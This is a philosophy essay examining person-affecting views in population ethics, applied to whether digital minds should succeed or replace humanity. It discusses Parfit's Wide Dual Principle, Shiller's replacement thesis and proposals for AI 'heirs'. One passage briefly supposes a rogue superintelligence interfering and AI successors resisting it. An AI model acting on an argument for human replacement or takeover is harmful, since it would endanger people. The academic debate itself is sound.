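Parfit uses the example of a general who always ends up on the winning side to argue that this proves less than it seems to. The general has military skill if he does it by winning battles, but not if he does it by changing sides whenever he is about to lose. Likewise, "worse for her child" sounds like a familiar appeal to somebody's interests, but it is true of Clare only in a sense that refers to no particular person.

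Philosophers call the first reading *de re*, about a particular thing, and the second *de dicto*, about whatever fits a description. In *Voices from another world*, Caspar Hare (2007) gives the second reading moral weight and calls his approach "role-affecting". In one of his examples, Mary conceives while recovering from an illness, when she could have waited and had a healthier child. She makes things "de dicto worse for the health of her future child", and Hare thinks she should have been concerned to avoid this.

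Hare's supporting case, which *Defending the de dicto approach to the non-identity problem* (Räsänen, 2023) sets out at length, concerns a state safety officer, Tess. She makes drivers wear seat belts, and a year later she finds that injuries in accidents have become less severe. A critic tells her that she has made things much worse for last year's victims, because accidents depend on split-second timing and most of these drivers would never have crashed if they had not spent five seconds fumbling with a clip. Hare answers that Tess has still done her job, which was to make things better for accident victims, whoever they turned out to be.

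If interests can attach to roles in this way, a narrow theorist can object to C after all, because our descendants, whoever they are, would have 40 instead of 80. The verdict on G seems to depend entirely on whether digital beings could be our descendants. They could not be our biological descendants, but people also speak of adopted children and heirs to a culture. Shiller calls digital successors our "artificial progeny". Tess and Mary have special responsibilities because of the positions they occupy, and people who deliberately create new minds and leave them the planet would have a comparable responsibility for how those minds fare. So there is a reasonable case for letting digital beings fill the role of our descendants.

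But the role of descendant gives no objection to G, whether or not digital beings can fill it. If they can, our descendants have 120 in G and 80 in H, so G is better for them. If they cannot, G contains no descendants, and so none whose lives go worse than those of descendants in H. It may be bad for the role to be empty, but that objection is no longer about how well anyone's life goes.

The conclusion also depends to a suspicious degree on which description is used. Digital beings can count as "future generations" but not as "future humans", so an account of roles needs an independent reason to prefer one description to the other.

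Boonin objects that Tess's case does not support the general idea. Her job might be to reduce the harm that accidents do, or to ensure that accident victims end up as healthy as possible. Only the second description parallels the choice between two possible children, and it cannot be right, because Tess could then succeed by steering accidents towards healthier people. Similarly, a new doctor with twice as many applicants as places could improve the health of "my patients" by accepting only the healthiest.

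G improves the lives of "our descendants" by the doctor's method of changing who fills that role. It resembles what the king does in Narveson's story, where he makes the Fervians happier by admitting Martians to the kingdom. One important difference is that the applicants the doctor turns away remain ill, while the humans of H never exist. This makes G less objectionable than the doctor's policy, but it doesn't show that filling a role with better-off individuals is an improvement for anyone.

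Räsänen defends the role reading with a case about contaminated water. An inspector can send the water to a rich district, where it will reduce some people's health from 100 to 90, or to a poor one, where it will reduce some people's from 80 to 75. If she does nothing, it will infect everyone in both districts. Räsänen thinks she should choose the rich district, although more health is lost there, because whoever falls ill will end up at 90 rather than 75. This judgement is plausible, but it gives little support to the role reading. The residents of both districts exist whatever she does, so ordinary concern for people who are already badly off explains the judgement just as well.

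Harrington (2022) is more hopeful in *Assessing the Person-Affecting Approach to the Non-Identity Problem*, which develops new cases in reply to Boonin. He wants to preserve the common belief that Mary wrongs Mariette, the particular child she has. A complaint made on behalf of whoever might have been Mary's child seems to lose some of that belief's appeal.

The most serious objections come from Harney (2023), in *The Interpersonal Comparative View of Welfare*. He considers views that compare each person in one outcome with a counterpart in the other, who may be a different person. He argues that such comparisons produce no value for any particular individual. They concern at best a "general individual", a set of possible people only one of whom will exist. He therefore calls these views pseudo person-affecting.

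Some beings also have no counterpart when the two populations differ in size. If G contained 150 billion digital beings and H contained 100 billion humans, 50 billion digital beings would have no counterpart, and their welfare would not affect the ranking even if they were miserable. Matching several of them with the same human would not solve this, because it would count that human's welfare several times.

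Harney adds that these views treat a loss to one person and a difference between two people as the same kind of thing. In the standing example, this undoes the narrow principle's clearest success. If digital beings fill the role of our descendants, then in K 8 billion people each lose 50 but 100 billion descendants each get 40 more, so adding up the differences ranks K above H. Someone who attaches interests to roles will need a separate reason to condemn the killing, such as a right not to be killed.

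### Shiller's argument for replacement

Shiller tries to show that beliefs most people already hold about future generations support replacement, given two assumptions. The first is that humans will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way. The second is that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and insatiable desires. He does not claim that replacement would benefit any particular person.

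These beliefs support what he calls the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, under which people should not improve their own lives by imposing far greater burdens on future generations, even if doing so would change who comes to exist. The cheap energy policy in C clearly violates this principle.

Shiller then adds what he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, the premise that people should make comparatively small sacrifices for a much better future. Like the first principle, it applies even if the choice changes who comes to exist. He offers no theory of why either principle is true, but he claims that anyone who accepts the first will find it hard to reject the second.

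Shiller next draws an analogy with Procreative Beneficence, a principle that the philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed for medical choices about reproduction. Under this principle, prospective parents should select, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. Shiller sees no reason to limit the options to biological children. If an artificial child would have a better life, the principle seems to favour that child. Shiller also wants to count the benefits to every generation after the next one, so he does not rest his argument on Savulescu's principle alone.

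Shiller argues that human lives are far from the best possible and use land, energy and materials that could support better ones. He therefore proposes the Artificial Replacement Thesis, which calls for engineering human extinction, but only once people can design artificial creatures that have significantly better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently.

Shiller's thesis is milder than "engineer extinction" suggests. He rules out forcing replacement on existing people against their wishes, and he does not ask anyone to commit suicide. Artificial beings could succeed one generation of humans, or each human generation could be much smaller than the one before. The last humans need not be lonely, because they would have one another and their artificial progeny. He would not bar anyone from having children, and he leaves open whether replacement is an obligation, concluding only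 that it would be the "good and decent thing" for the species to do. He therefore defends G, not K, and only if G burdens existing people comparatively little.

### From not lowering welfare to raising it

The argument depends most on the step from nonmaleficence to beneficence. One could resist this step by saying that harming people is worse than merely allowing them to have worse lives. Shiller considers this distinction highly suspect in general. It is also hard to apply to the choice between H and G, because having human children is as much an act as building digital ones.

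Another response is that people must not lower the welfare of others but need not raise it. That makes sense for Ruth, whose child will exist whatever she does. But the choice between H and G neither raises nor lowers anyone's welfare, because one option produces a group at 80 and the other produces a different group at 120. Shiller's best argument uses this non-identity problem against the response. He argues that a duty not to lower welfare can here only be a duty not to choose the lower level, which is the same as a duty to choose the higher one.

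A critic might say that history is already heading towards H, so C would be a reduction, which is forbidden, and G would be an increase, which is optional. Shiller replies that when the future depends so heavily on what people choose, there may be no fact about where it is heading apart from their choice. That seems a little too quick, since humans have always had human children and H continues the pattern. But it is unclear why the existing pattern should matter morally. If digital beings had already taken over, the same reasoning would make a return to humans at 80 a forbidden reduction.

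The critic would do better with a fixed standard, such as that people must not leave their successors worse off than they are themselves. C fails this test, H passes it, and G does more than it requires. The position is coherent, but it gives no moral reason against a policy that Parfit calls Lesser Depletion. Under this policy, the present generation uses up resources, and later people are much better off than people today but far worse off than other people would have been with conservation. Parfit thinks that there is still some moral reason against the policy.

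Clare's child and Sarah's both live to forty, so a standard based only on how well the child fares must treat the two women alike. Anyone who thinks that only Clare acts wrongly is comparing the lives she could have created, as Shiller does. To avoid his conclusion, they need a relevant difference between Clare's choice and the choice between H and G. Perhaps it matters that either child would be Clare's own, or that a two-month delay burdens her so little. The second difference would be decisive if living people had a great deal to lose from having no human descendants.

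Shiller has another argument for linking the two principles. Most large policies do some good and some harm in the far future. If people had special reasons not to cause the harm and no reasons to produce the good, they might have to reject policies that are beneficial on the whole. So improvements must have some moral weight. This argument is less convincing, because good effects might offset bad ones without giving anybody a reason to produce them for their own sake. A surgeon may cause pain to cure a patient, but it does not follow that she has a reason to create new patients who would enjoy being cured.

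### Objections to Shiller and ways out

Shiller answers three objections. The first is that human imperfections give life depth, and that achievements mean more when failure is possible. He grants much of this but replies that designers could give artificial creatures any imperfections that would benefit them, including mortality or a gambling problem. Nobody teaches children to manage money badly so that being solvent later will mean more to them, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had just the right amount of misery.

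The next objection is that technology could improve humans instead. Shiller expects designing good lives from scratch to be easier than repairing human bodies, which evolution did not make easy to fix, and he points out that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. His forecast may be wrong, and if medicine could raise the humans of H to 120, G would lose its advantage in the running example, where both futures have the same number of successors. Shiller would then have to rely on the claim that the same resources could support more digital beings than humans.

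The last objection is that humans contribute to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could differ from one another far more than humans do, that humanity has greatly damaged natural diversity, and that it may be unfair to create worse-off beings for the sake of variety. He also allows that a token number of humans could remain in small communities, so his argument does not strictly require extinction, only that human lives not take up resources that could support many better ones. He suggests, too, that much of the Earth could return to its natural state, which is hard to reconcile with a footnote where he finds it about equally plausible to replace all wild animals.

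Shiller acknowledges that some readers will treat the conclusion as a sign that one of his assumptions is false, and he names three places where they might object. They could deny that artificial minds are possible, or that anyone could know they existed. He finds this reasonable, especially the doubt about knowledge, but it doesn't answer the moral question, and a better understanding of minds might refute it. They could also say that humans have some value that nothing else could replace. He can think of only one obvious candidate, being the product of undirected natural forces, and considers it ad hoc to treat that as a chief virtue.

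Finally, they could hold that people owe little to future generations, which is the response available to a defender of the narrow principle. Shiller calls this an extreme view with few adherents. It blocks his argument completely, but it also requires giving up the Future Nonmaleficence Principle and, with it, the objection to C.

### Successors as a fallback

Shiller asks whether humanity should continue, assuming that it could. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, consider what to do if humanity cannot survive. They imagine a slow threat, such as irreversible climate change or repeated epidemics of incurable viruses, because a sudden nuclear war would leave no time to prepare. They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value, that their extinction would be a loss for the universe, and that creating artificial "heirs" might preserve some of that value.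 In the standing example, they compare G with E rather than with H.

One proposal is to create humanoid robots, many of them modelled on particular people. The idea comes from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans for a robot to take the place of her seriously ill daughter by learning to imitate her. A robot modelled on someone would receive that person's memories as stories, images and sounds, along with their main character traits. Such robots have a stronger claim to be our descendants than Shiller's artificial creatures, which designers might make quite unlike humans.

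Since nobody could build billions of these robots, someone would have to decide whom to copy and which traits to keep. Lavazza and Vilaça would leave this decision to a machine-learning algorithm, because they doubt that the world could agree democratically in time. They accept that training data and designers can introduce bias, but hope that expert supervision would reduce it. The algorithm probably wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because people would still have to agree on what it should count as a flourishing society.

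In his commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Alexandre Erler describes the proposal as an insurance policy. He worries that adopting it would mean accepting extinction too soon, and that the effort might be better spent preventing it, including through AI safety work. A rogue superintelligence might also interfere with the plan. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of artificial successors could resist it if enough of them were ready. Erler answers that a friendly system powerful enough to resist a superintelligence should also be able to stop it from wiping out humanity. Still, he thinks it would be irresponsible not to plan for the worst case.

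Erler has a deeper doubt about how much value the heirs would preserve. Lavazza and Vilaça think their robots would probably not be conscious in the way humans are, but argue that they could still behave morally, extend knowledge and perhaps even restart sentient life from chemical ingredients. Erler asks how many people would want extra years of life as something like a sleepwalker, even if they wrote a great novel that no one would consciously read. He also imagines a world of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, that achieve ever greater things with nobody there to notice. He concludes that the case for artificial successors would be much stronger if they were conscious.

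The narrow principle implies that even conscious successors would not make G better than E, unless perhaps they were copies of particular people. Erler notes that, on some theories, a person survives as long as her mental states, including her memories and beliefs, are connected in a sufficiently strong chain. If a robot could continue that chain, she might outlive the human species, and Erler calls this kind of extinction "benign". He is not fully persuaded by the assumptions needed for people to survive as unconscious machines. But if a conscious copy were the same person as someone now alive, the narrow principle would count the copy's good years as a benefit to that person.

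## Parfit's wide principle and existential benefits

For much of his life Parfit thought that only an impersonal principle could explain what is wrong with cheap energy. Such a principle ranks futures by the quality of the lives in them, regardless of whom the difference benefits or harms. In his last essay Parfit calls this belief a bad mistake. Many people reject impersonal principles because they think the part of morality concerned with well-being should be about what is good or bad for people. He came to believe that they can keep that view and still condemn cheap energy, provided they accept that creating someone can benefit her.

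### Good for someone without being better for her

The term "existential benefit" comes from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. It refers to the good someone receives by coming into existence with a life worth living. Someone who comes into existence with a wretched life suffers an existential harm. In the running example, each future human in H receives an existential benefit of 80, and each digital being in G receives one of 120.

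Many people deny that there are existential benefits. They argue that an outcome benefits you only if some alternative would have been worse for you. If your parents had never had you, you would not have existed, so that could not have been worse for you. Your existence therefore cannot have benefited you, however happy you are.

Parfit rejects the premise that all benefits are comparative in this way. Some kinds of goodness are comparative. For example, nobody can tell how good a sports team is without knowing how it does against other teams. But how good a weightlifter is depends only on how much she can lift. Parfit thinks most of the good things in life are good in this non-comparative way. Having friends is better than having none, but that comparison is not what makes friendship good. Similarly, a happy life can be good for the person who lives it, even though never existing would not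 have been worse for her.

Parfit's argument is most persuasive when applied to suffering. Suppose that Sam will either have fifty years of suffering or never exist. It would clearly be worse if he existed. But someone who thinks that all harms are comparative cannot explain this by its effect on Sam, because if he never existed, there would be nobody for whom that was better. Parfit explains it by saying that Sam's life would be bad for him, while never existing would not be. He adds that if filling an existing Sam's life with suffering would harm him, creating him with that life would harm him just as much.

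Some defenders of the narrow principle make an exception for wretched lives, so they accept existential harms but deny existential benefits. Parfit says that this view "could not" be true, because if a bad life can be bad for someone without any comparison, a good life can be good for someone without one. He allows only that our reasons not to harm people may be stronger than our reasons to benefit them. Nebel, in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, tries to show how a miserable life could be worse for someone than never existing while a happy life is not better. He starts from a similar asymmetry about early death and explains both with conditional goods, which have value only under some condition. If that explanation is coherent, Parfit was wrong that no such view could be true, though the view might still be false.

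In *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, McMahan (2012) says that existence can be good for a person, but he avoids saying that it can be better for her than never existing. "Better" would imply that never existing is worse for her, and he thinks nothing can be worse for someone who never exists. According to *The Worseness of Nonexistence*, many philosophers find it incoherent to compare how good two states of affairs are for someone who exists in only one of them.

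Others think McMahan concedes too much. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz hold that existing can be better for a person even though never existing would not have been worse for her, and *Glad to be alive* (2023) defends such comparisons for anyone who does exist. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015), in *On the social and personal value of existence*, go further and argue that never existing can be worse for a potential person. Greaves and Cusbert (2021), in *Comparing existence and non-existence*, examine the argument that such comparisons are impossible because merely possible people do not exist. They object that this argument would also imply that no world is better than any other for any person.

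This dispute matters less to the choice between human and digital successors than it may seem. If Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve are right, G may be worse by 80 units for each of the 100 billion humans who would have lived in H. But H is then worse by 120 units for each of the digital beings who would have lived in G. Any argument that unborn humans have an interest in existing applies equally to unborn digital beings, whose interest is larger in this example.

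### The Wide Principle and circular rankings

Parfit's Wide Principle holds that one outcome is in one way worse than another if the people in it benefit less than the people in the other outcome would have. This agrees with the narrow principle when the same people exist in both outcomes, but the two can differ sharply when different people exist. C is worse for nobody than H, but it gives each later human a benefit of 40, whereas H would have given other humans 80 each, so C is in one way worse on the Wide Principle.

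(More recent work sometimes uses "wide" differently. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024) applies the label to views on which people are permitted but not required to create happy people. Parfit's principle is not wide in that sense, because it counts each happy person as an improvement.)

Parfit also uses the wide principle because the narrow principle can rank outcomes in a circle. In his Case Two, three people might live for different lengths of time, and each extra year is an equal benefit.

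| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | never exists | 140 |
| B | 80 | never exists | 60 | 140 |
| C | never exists | 60 | 80 | 140 |

(His outcome C is not the cheap-energy future.) Only Tom exists in both A and B, and he lives longer in B, so the narrow principle ranks A below B. Only Harry exists in both B and C, so it ranks B below C. Only Dick exists in both C and A, so it ranks C below A. Each outcome is therefore worse than one of the others.

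Such a ranking need not be contradictory. One team may always beat a second, which always beats a third, which always beats the first. But Parfit points out that if "better" worked like this, a series of improvements could leave the world worse than it began, and it would be very unclear which of them anyone had reason to make. The Wide Principle avoids the circle by considering each outcome separately. Each gives one person eighty years and another sixty, so all three are equally good.

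In Parfit's Case Three, Mary and Kate give way to Kate and Ruth, and then to Ruth and Jill. The narrow principle favours both steps. The Wide Principle rules out both because the total years fall from 120 to 85 to 40. In the first step, the narrow principle counts Kate's ten extra years but not the difference between the seventy years Mary would have had and the twenty-five Ruth will have. He calls it an obvious mistake to ignore such facts. The narrow comparison of H with G likewise leaves out 100 billion lives in each future.

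### Benefits to all and benefits to each

When two outcomes contain different numbers of people, "benefiting people more" can mean two things. On the Wide Collective Principle, an outcome is in one way better if it gives people a greater total of benefits, while on the Wide Individual Principle, it is in one way better if it benefits each person more. In 1984, Parfit considered only the collective version and rejected it because it seemed to lead to what he named the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any large population with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives were barely worth living.

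In his last essay, Parfit combines the two in his Wide Dual Principle, which says that an outcome is in one way better if it gives people a greater total benefit, and in another way better if it benefits each person more. He sent the essay to a journal on 1 January 2017, describing it as unfinished and lacking a conclusion, and died early the next morning. McMahan prepared the text for publication.

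Like the total view, the collective principle ranks G first, followed by K, H and E. So K again ranks above H, although it kills everyone now alive. A defender of person-affecting views who accepts existential benefits to condemn cheap energy therefore loses the narrow principle's clear verdict against K.

Adding the individual principle does not help future humans. The dual principle still favours the digital successors in G, because they have more benefits in total than the later humans of H and each of them benefits more. *Group prioritarianism*, which opposes replacing humanity with AI, concedes that human survival is particularly hard to justify in terms of welfare once people could create a group of what it calls "supers".

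The dual principle does favor having human successors over having none. Everyone in H and E has 80, so the two futures are equal in benefit per person, and H is better because it has far more benefits in total. But the same reasoning also favors digital successors over none.

Parfit's dual principle does not settle whether K or H is better. K benefits people more in total, but it does not benefit each person more, since 8 billion people have only 30. Parfit set such cases aside, saying that inequality raises complications best considered elsewhere.

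In *On Parfit's Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle*, Masny (2019) considers several ways to extend the principle to unequal outcomes. One is to measure benefits to each by average welfare. Another is to say that an outcome benefits each person more only when it dominates the other. When the populations are the same size, one outcome dominates if we can pair its people with those in the other so that nobody does worse than her counterpart and somebody does better. If neither outcome dominates, we must decide whether the total determines the ranking or the outcomes cannot be ranked. These proposals give the following results for K and H.

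| How to compare benefits to each | Benefits to each | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Average welfare | K better, at about 113 against 80 | K better |
| Dominance, with the total deciding if neither dominates | No ranking | K better |
| Dominance, with no overall ranking if neither dominates | No ranking | No ranking |

None of them ranks H above K. The average is the least attractive, because it can favour adding misery to adding happiness. Masny starts with ten people at 100 and shows that, if benefits to each are measured this way, adding one person at −100 is better than adding ten people at 10, since the ten reduce the average by much more. He tentatively prefers dominance with the total as the deciding factor. One reason is that an empty world contains nobody whose benefit we could compare with anyone else's. If a missing comparison prevented any overall ranking, we could not say that one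 excellent life is better than no life at all, and Parfit's whole approach depends on that claim.

Someone who cares about equality for its own sake could still object to K. But she would also have some objection to G, since the digital beings there are much better off than the last humans.

### Vast numbers of lives barely worth living

Digital minds might be extremely numerous and have lives that are only just good. According to *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad asked experts how long it would take for digital minds to match the collective welfare capacity of a trillion humans. The collective principle would favour such a digital population over a smaller, much happier human one if the digital population had more total welfare. Parfit hoped that the individual principle would avoid this conclusion.

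In Parfit's Case Ten, either one million people exist at level 1,000 or 100 billion exist at level 1. The larger population has about a hundred times the total benefit, but each of its members receives about a thousandth of the benefit. Parfit thinks it plausible that the difference in benefit per person matters much more in this case, so the smaller population is better. He concludes that the dual principle does not imply the Repugnant Conclusion.

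Masny shows that this conclusion does not follow, because Parfit also says that much greater benefits to all would outweigh slightly greater benefits to each. Masny interprets "much" and "slightly" as claims about ratios. In Case Ten, the ratio for benefits to each is ten times the ratio for benefits to all, which is enough to make the smaller, happier population better. But if the larger population contained 10 trillion people instead of 100 billion, it would have 10,000 times the total benefits of the smaller one, while benefits to each would still differ by a factor of 1,000. If a tenfold difference between the ratios was enough to make the happier population better, it should also be enough to make the larger one better. Requiring a hundredfold difference would only increase the number of people needed.

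The individual principle makes a considerable practical difference. If the alternative to the 100 billion later humans of H, at 80 each, is a population of digital beings at 1 each, the collective principle favours the digital beings once there are more than 80 of them for every human. The simplest version of the dual principle that Masny discusses gives equal importance to the ratio of total benefits and the ratio of benefits per individual. Since each human benefits 80 times as much, the digital beings' total benefit must be more than 80 times the humans' total, which requires more than 6,400 digital beings for every human. Their numbers might still reach that level if digital minds can be mass-produced, as Shulman and Bostrom envisage.

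At the end of the essay, Parfit suggests a stronger safeguard, under which no increase in total benefits could make up for a great loss in the quality of people's lives. Masny tests a version in which a greater total benefit can outweigh a greater benefit per person only if the benefits per person differ by no more than a factor of ten. Suppose that a thousand people could exist with a benefit of 100 each, or a million with 10 each, or a billion with 1 each. Each step multiplies the total benefit by a hundred and divides the benefit per person by ten, so each counts as an improvement. But the benefit per person falls by a factor of a hundred from the first population to the last, so the limit makes the last population worse than the first. The ranking is therefore circular, and Parfit objected to the narrow principle for the same kind of circularity.

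Another of Parfit's late papers offers a possible way to avoid the bad conclusion. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, reconstruct his final position and combine the dual principle with what he called the Imprecise Lexical View. On that view, the existence of many people with a high quality of life is better than that of any number of people whose lives are worth living but in certain ways much less good. The second group's lives would lack the best things in life, such as art, science and deep friendship. Because these goods differ in kind from ordinary pleasures, Parfit thought that some outcomes can be compared only roughly. He could therefore deny that each small step down in quality is a definite improvement, and so block the series of steps that leads to that conclusion. Masny's argument assumes that there is no such imprecision.

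I find nothing incoherent in this, but it helps humans only if digital lives are poor.

This reply seems coherent, but it protects a high quality of life, whoever has it, rather than humans in particular. It counts against a galaxy of minds that feel mild contentment and do nothing else, but not against the digital beings of G if they have art, science and friendships of their own. If these are better than ours, the reply favours the digital beings. Beard and Kaczmarek quote Parfit's hope that "future humans, or supra-humans" will achieve great goods that we cannot now imagine.

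### Giving existential benefits less weight

The Two-Tier View accepts existential benefits but gives them less weight than benefits to people who would exist anyway. McMahan makes the most careful case for it.

He distinguishes two ways in which existential benefits could have weight. They have cancelling weight if the good in a life can make up for the bad in the same life, and reason-giving weight if they provide a reason to create that life. The philosopher David Benatar denies that they have even cancelling weight, so on his view it is bad to create any life that contains some harm, unless benefits to others outweigh it.

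McMahan replies with a choice between two couples, only one of which can have birth control. One couple's child would live for two years in unremitting pain, while the other's would live for eighty very happy years but suffer slightly more pain in total. If only the harms counted, we should prevent the happy life. McMahan takes this to show that existential benefits have cancelling weight, meaning that they can offset the harms in a life, and he proposes discounting them only as reasons to create people.

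His argument for the discount compares three ways of providing twenty more years of life. We could ensure that a person who will live to eighty exists instead of a different person who would live to sixty. We could enable a particular future person to live to eighty instead of sixty. Or we could do the same for someone alive now. Replacing one possible person with another seems as good as helping the future person, as in Parfit's two medical programmes. Helping the future person seems as good as helping the living one. But helping the living person seems better than replacing one possible person with another, so the three judgements cannot all be true.

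McMahan is inclined to give up the claim that replacing one possible person with another is as good as helping a particular future person. If we neglect the future person, he can truly think that he lost twenty years he could have had without making anyone worse off. McMahan calls this "a bitter thought". If we help him instead, the new person who lives to sixty has no such thought, because her alternative was never to exist.

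In a choice between K and H, the 8 billion victims of K would have bitter thoughts of this kind, and nobody in H would. But discounting existential benefits protects the victims only if the discount is very large, because K ranks above H once existential benefits have more than a tenth of the weight of ordinary ones. Between K and E, the threshold is only a thirtieth, because the digital beings' whole 12,000 billion counts against the victims' loss of 400 billion.

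It is doubtful that McMahan would accept so large a discount. In one of his cases, we can either give a future person five more years or ensure that a new person who lives to eighty exists instead of one who lives to forty. He finds it difficult to accept that the reason to provide the five years could be stronger. But it would be stronger if existential benefits had less than an eighth of the usual weight. Anyone who shares his reaction therefore needs a weight of at least an eighth, which is enough to rank K above H. (This concerns only how benefits compare. McMahan could still object to K because it involves killing.)

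A larger discount would not remove the problem, because large enough numbers can outweigh any fixed discount. At a weight of 0.05, H ranks above K in the standing example. But if both futures had 250 billion successors instead of 100 billion, K would rank higher. McMahan recognises the same difficulty in small cases. Unless the discount is extremely high, creating someone who will live for eighty years outweighs saving someone who has only two years left. He also considers a second discount for cases where the alternative is to create nobody, but it has the same limitation.

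The view also supports much of Shiller's position. In the comparison of G with H, existing people lose nothing, so giving existential benefits any weight above zero favours digital successors. Even at a weight of 0.01, the successors' advantage would justify a sacrifice of up to 5 units by each person now alive.

Parfit objects to the discount itself. Suppose that either Tom and Dick each live to forty, or Tom lives to eighty and Dick never exists. Most people prefer the second outcome, and the Two-Tier View explains this by giving more weight to Tom's extra forty years. Parfit replies that Dick's forty years would be no less good for Dick even though he would otherwise never have existed. He prefers to explain the judgement by how much each person benefits, since the same total is better when fewer people share it. That explanation gives no reason against K, because H and K contain the same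 number of people.

He also argues that the Two-Tier View leads to the circle in Case Two. Moving from A to B gives Tom twenty more years, an ordinary benefit. It also replaces Dick's eighty years with Harry's sixty, a loss of twenty years in existential benefits. If existential benefits count for even slightly less than ordinary ones, B is better than A. By the same reasoning, C is better than B, and A is better than C.

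Parfit considers a reply from the philosopher Larry Temkin, who suggests that the ranking may depend on which outcomes are possible. If only A and B are possible, A is worse, because it is worse for Tom and better for nobody who exists in both. If all three are possible, they are equally good, because each is worse for one person than some alternative, and by the same amount. Parfit answers that the goodness of an outcome cannot depend on what anyone can bring about. It is better if ten people survive than if five do, whether or not anyone could have saved them.

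But he thinks a similar claim about acts may be true. You need not risk your life to save one stranger, but if you could save two strangers at the same risk, it would be wrong to take the risk and save only one. So whether an act is wrong can depend on your other options. Similarly, Tom has a justified complaint if we choose A when B was the only alternative. If C was also available, every choice would leave somebody with an equally good complaint, so no complaint would be decisive.

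This reply would save the Two-Tier View as an account of what we ought to do, but give it up as a ranking of outcomes. Temkin goes further, accepting that narrow person-affecting views threaten the principle that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second better than a third, the first must be better than the third. He concludes that we must seriously rethink our understanding of the good. For someone who agrees with him, the circle in Case Two is not enough to refute the Two-Tier View.

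### What we owe to people who already exist

Parfit's own concession to existing people also concerns what we ought to do. In his Case Five, we can either give Jack one more year of life or cause Jane to exist, who would live twenty years longer than Sally. Under the Wide Principle, Jane's existence is the better outcome, with 150 years of life against 131. This ranking cannot change as time passes, so if we ought to save Jack when he is about to die, as Parfit finds fairly plausible, we ought to do something that makes things go worse.

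He suggests two general principles that would support this. One is that we ought to give some benefits to actual people instead of greater benefits to people who would otherwise never exist. The other is that we ought to give some benefits to people who exist now instead of greater benefits to future people. Under either principle, someone could agree that K is the better outcome and still hold that we ought to choose H.

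Whether they block K depends on how much greater the other benefits may be. In Jack's case, one year for him takes priority over a difference of twenty years between Jane and Sally. In K, the successors' advantage is only ten times what existing people lose. If this twenty-to-one ratio is acceptable and also applies to very large groups, the duty to existing people is strong enough to rule out K. But Parfit says only that we should sometimes give the lesser benefit, without specifying a ratio. And if digital lives were good enough, or if both futures had enough successors, the successors' advantage would be more than twenty times the loss to existing people.

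K also involves killing, while leaving Jack to die does not. Most people think killing is harder to justify than failing to save, and Parfit's principle about acts that make things go much worse allows for this, since it exempts us when the better alternative violates someone's rights. A right not to be killed would protect the 8 billion even if the successors' advantage were a hundred times their loss. But this right is not part of the Wide Principle, and it would not apply to every way of reaching the same outcome. Suppose an accident is about to kill everyone now alive and leave digital beings in their place, and one engineer can prevent it. She would kill nobody by doing nothing, so we need something like the duty to save Jack to explain why she should act.

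The digital beings would have reason to be glad if the engineer did nothing. Parfit makes a similar point against the claim that an act can be wrong only if it wrongs somebody. Nobody can complain if we do not create happy people, but any happy people we do create have reason to be grateful. He allows that avoiding justified complaints may matter more than giving people reasons for gratitude, though he thinks the difference is one of degree. The engineer would have to weigh 8 billion complaints against the gratitude of 100 billion beings.

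Parfit warns against relying too heavily on duties to people who already exist. If each generation protects itself from small harms by causing greater harms to later people, the quality of life will keep falling, and together the generations might "wreck the Earth". These duties must therefore have limited strength, or they would again permit cheap energy.

It also gives no reason to reject G, where existing people have everything they have in H. If each of them instead had one unit less in G than in H, they would lose 8 billion units in total and their successors would have 4,000 billion more than the humans of H, a ratio of 500 to 1. This ratio is far higher than the one in Jack's case, and Parfit never said whether the duty extends that far. His draft contains a note to himself, "some material to be added here", at the point where he concludes that we ought to save Jack.

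## Which people count when there are several options

With two options, each person exists in both or in only one. With three, a person may exist in two but not the third, and person-affecting views differ on whether her interests then count. This matters for digital successors because, under some views, adding an option that nobody takes can make it required, rather than forbidden, to kill humans and replace them with digital beings.

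### Six decision rules

Presentism counts only the people alive at the time of the choice, so the right option is the one that is best for them. Necessitarianism counts only necessary people, meaning those who will exist whichever option someone chooses. A child due next month counts for a necessitarian but not for a presentist. In choices about the far future, present people and necessary people are nearly the same group, because large policies soon change whom people conceive.

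Actualists count everyone who ever actually exists, including future people, but not those who would have existed only if somebody had chosen differently. Hare distinguishes two versions. On strong actualism, you judge every option by the interests of the people who will exist given what you actually do. On weak actualism, an option is permissible only if no other option is better for the people who would exist if you took it.

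*Repugnance and replacement* (Michael St Jules, 2024) describes the economist Partha Dasgupta's view as having two steps. The first step rules out any option that is worse than another containing exactly the same number of people. The second chooses, from the remaining options, the one that is best for the necessary people. St Jules calls this version "wide-ish". A fully narrow version compares two options in the first step only if they contain exactly the same individuals. A fully wide version, in the second step, also gives weight to the average welfare of contingent people.

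Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* proposes harm minimisation, which means choosing the option with the smallest total harm to the people who exist in it. The harm to a person in an option is the gap between her welfare there and the highest welfare she has in any available option, with nonexistence counted as zero. This produces the procreation asymmetry. Creating someone with welfare of +5 does no harm if no available option would have been better for her, while creating someone with welfare of −5 does 5 units of harm, because her welfare would have counted as zero if she had never existed.

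Teruji Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, builds four views out of comparisons between pairs of options. For options *x* and *y*, let *S* be the difference in total welfare for people who exist in both. Let *M* be the difference in total welfare for people with bad lives who exist in only one, and *L* the same difference for people with good lives who exist in only one. The strength of the reason to choose *x* is then:

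- on the narrow, hard view, *S* + (*M* offset by *L*)
- on the narrow, soft view, (*S* + *M*) offset by *L*

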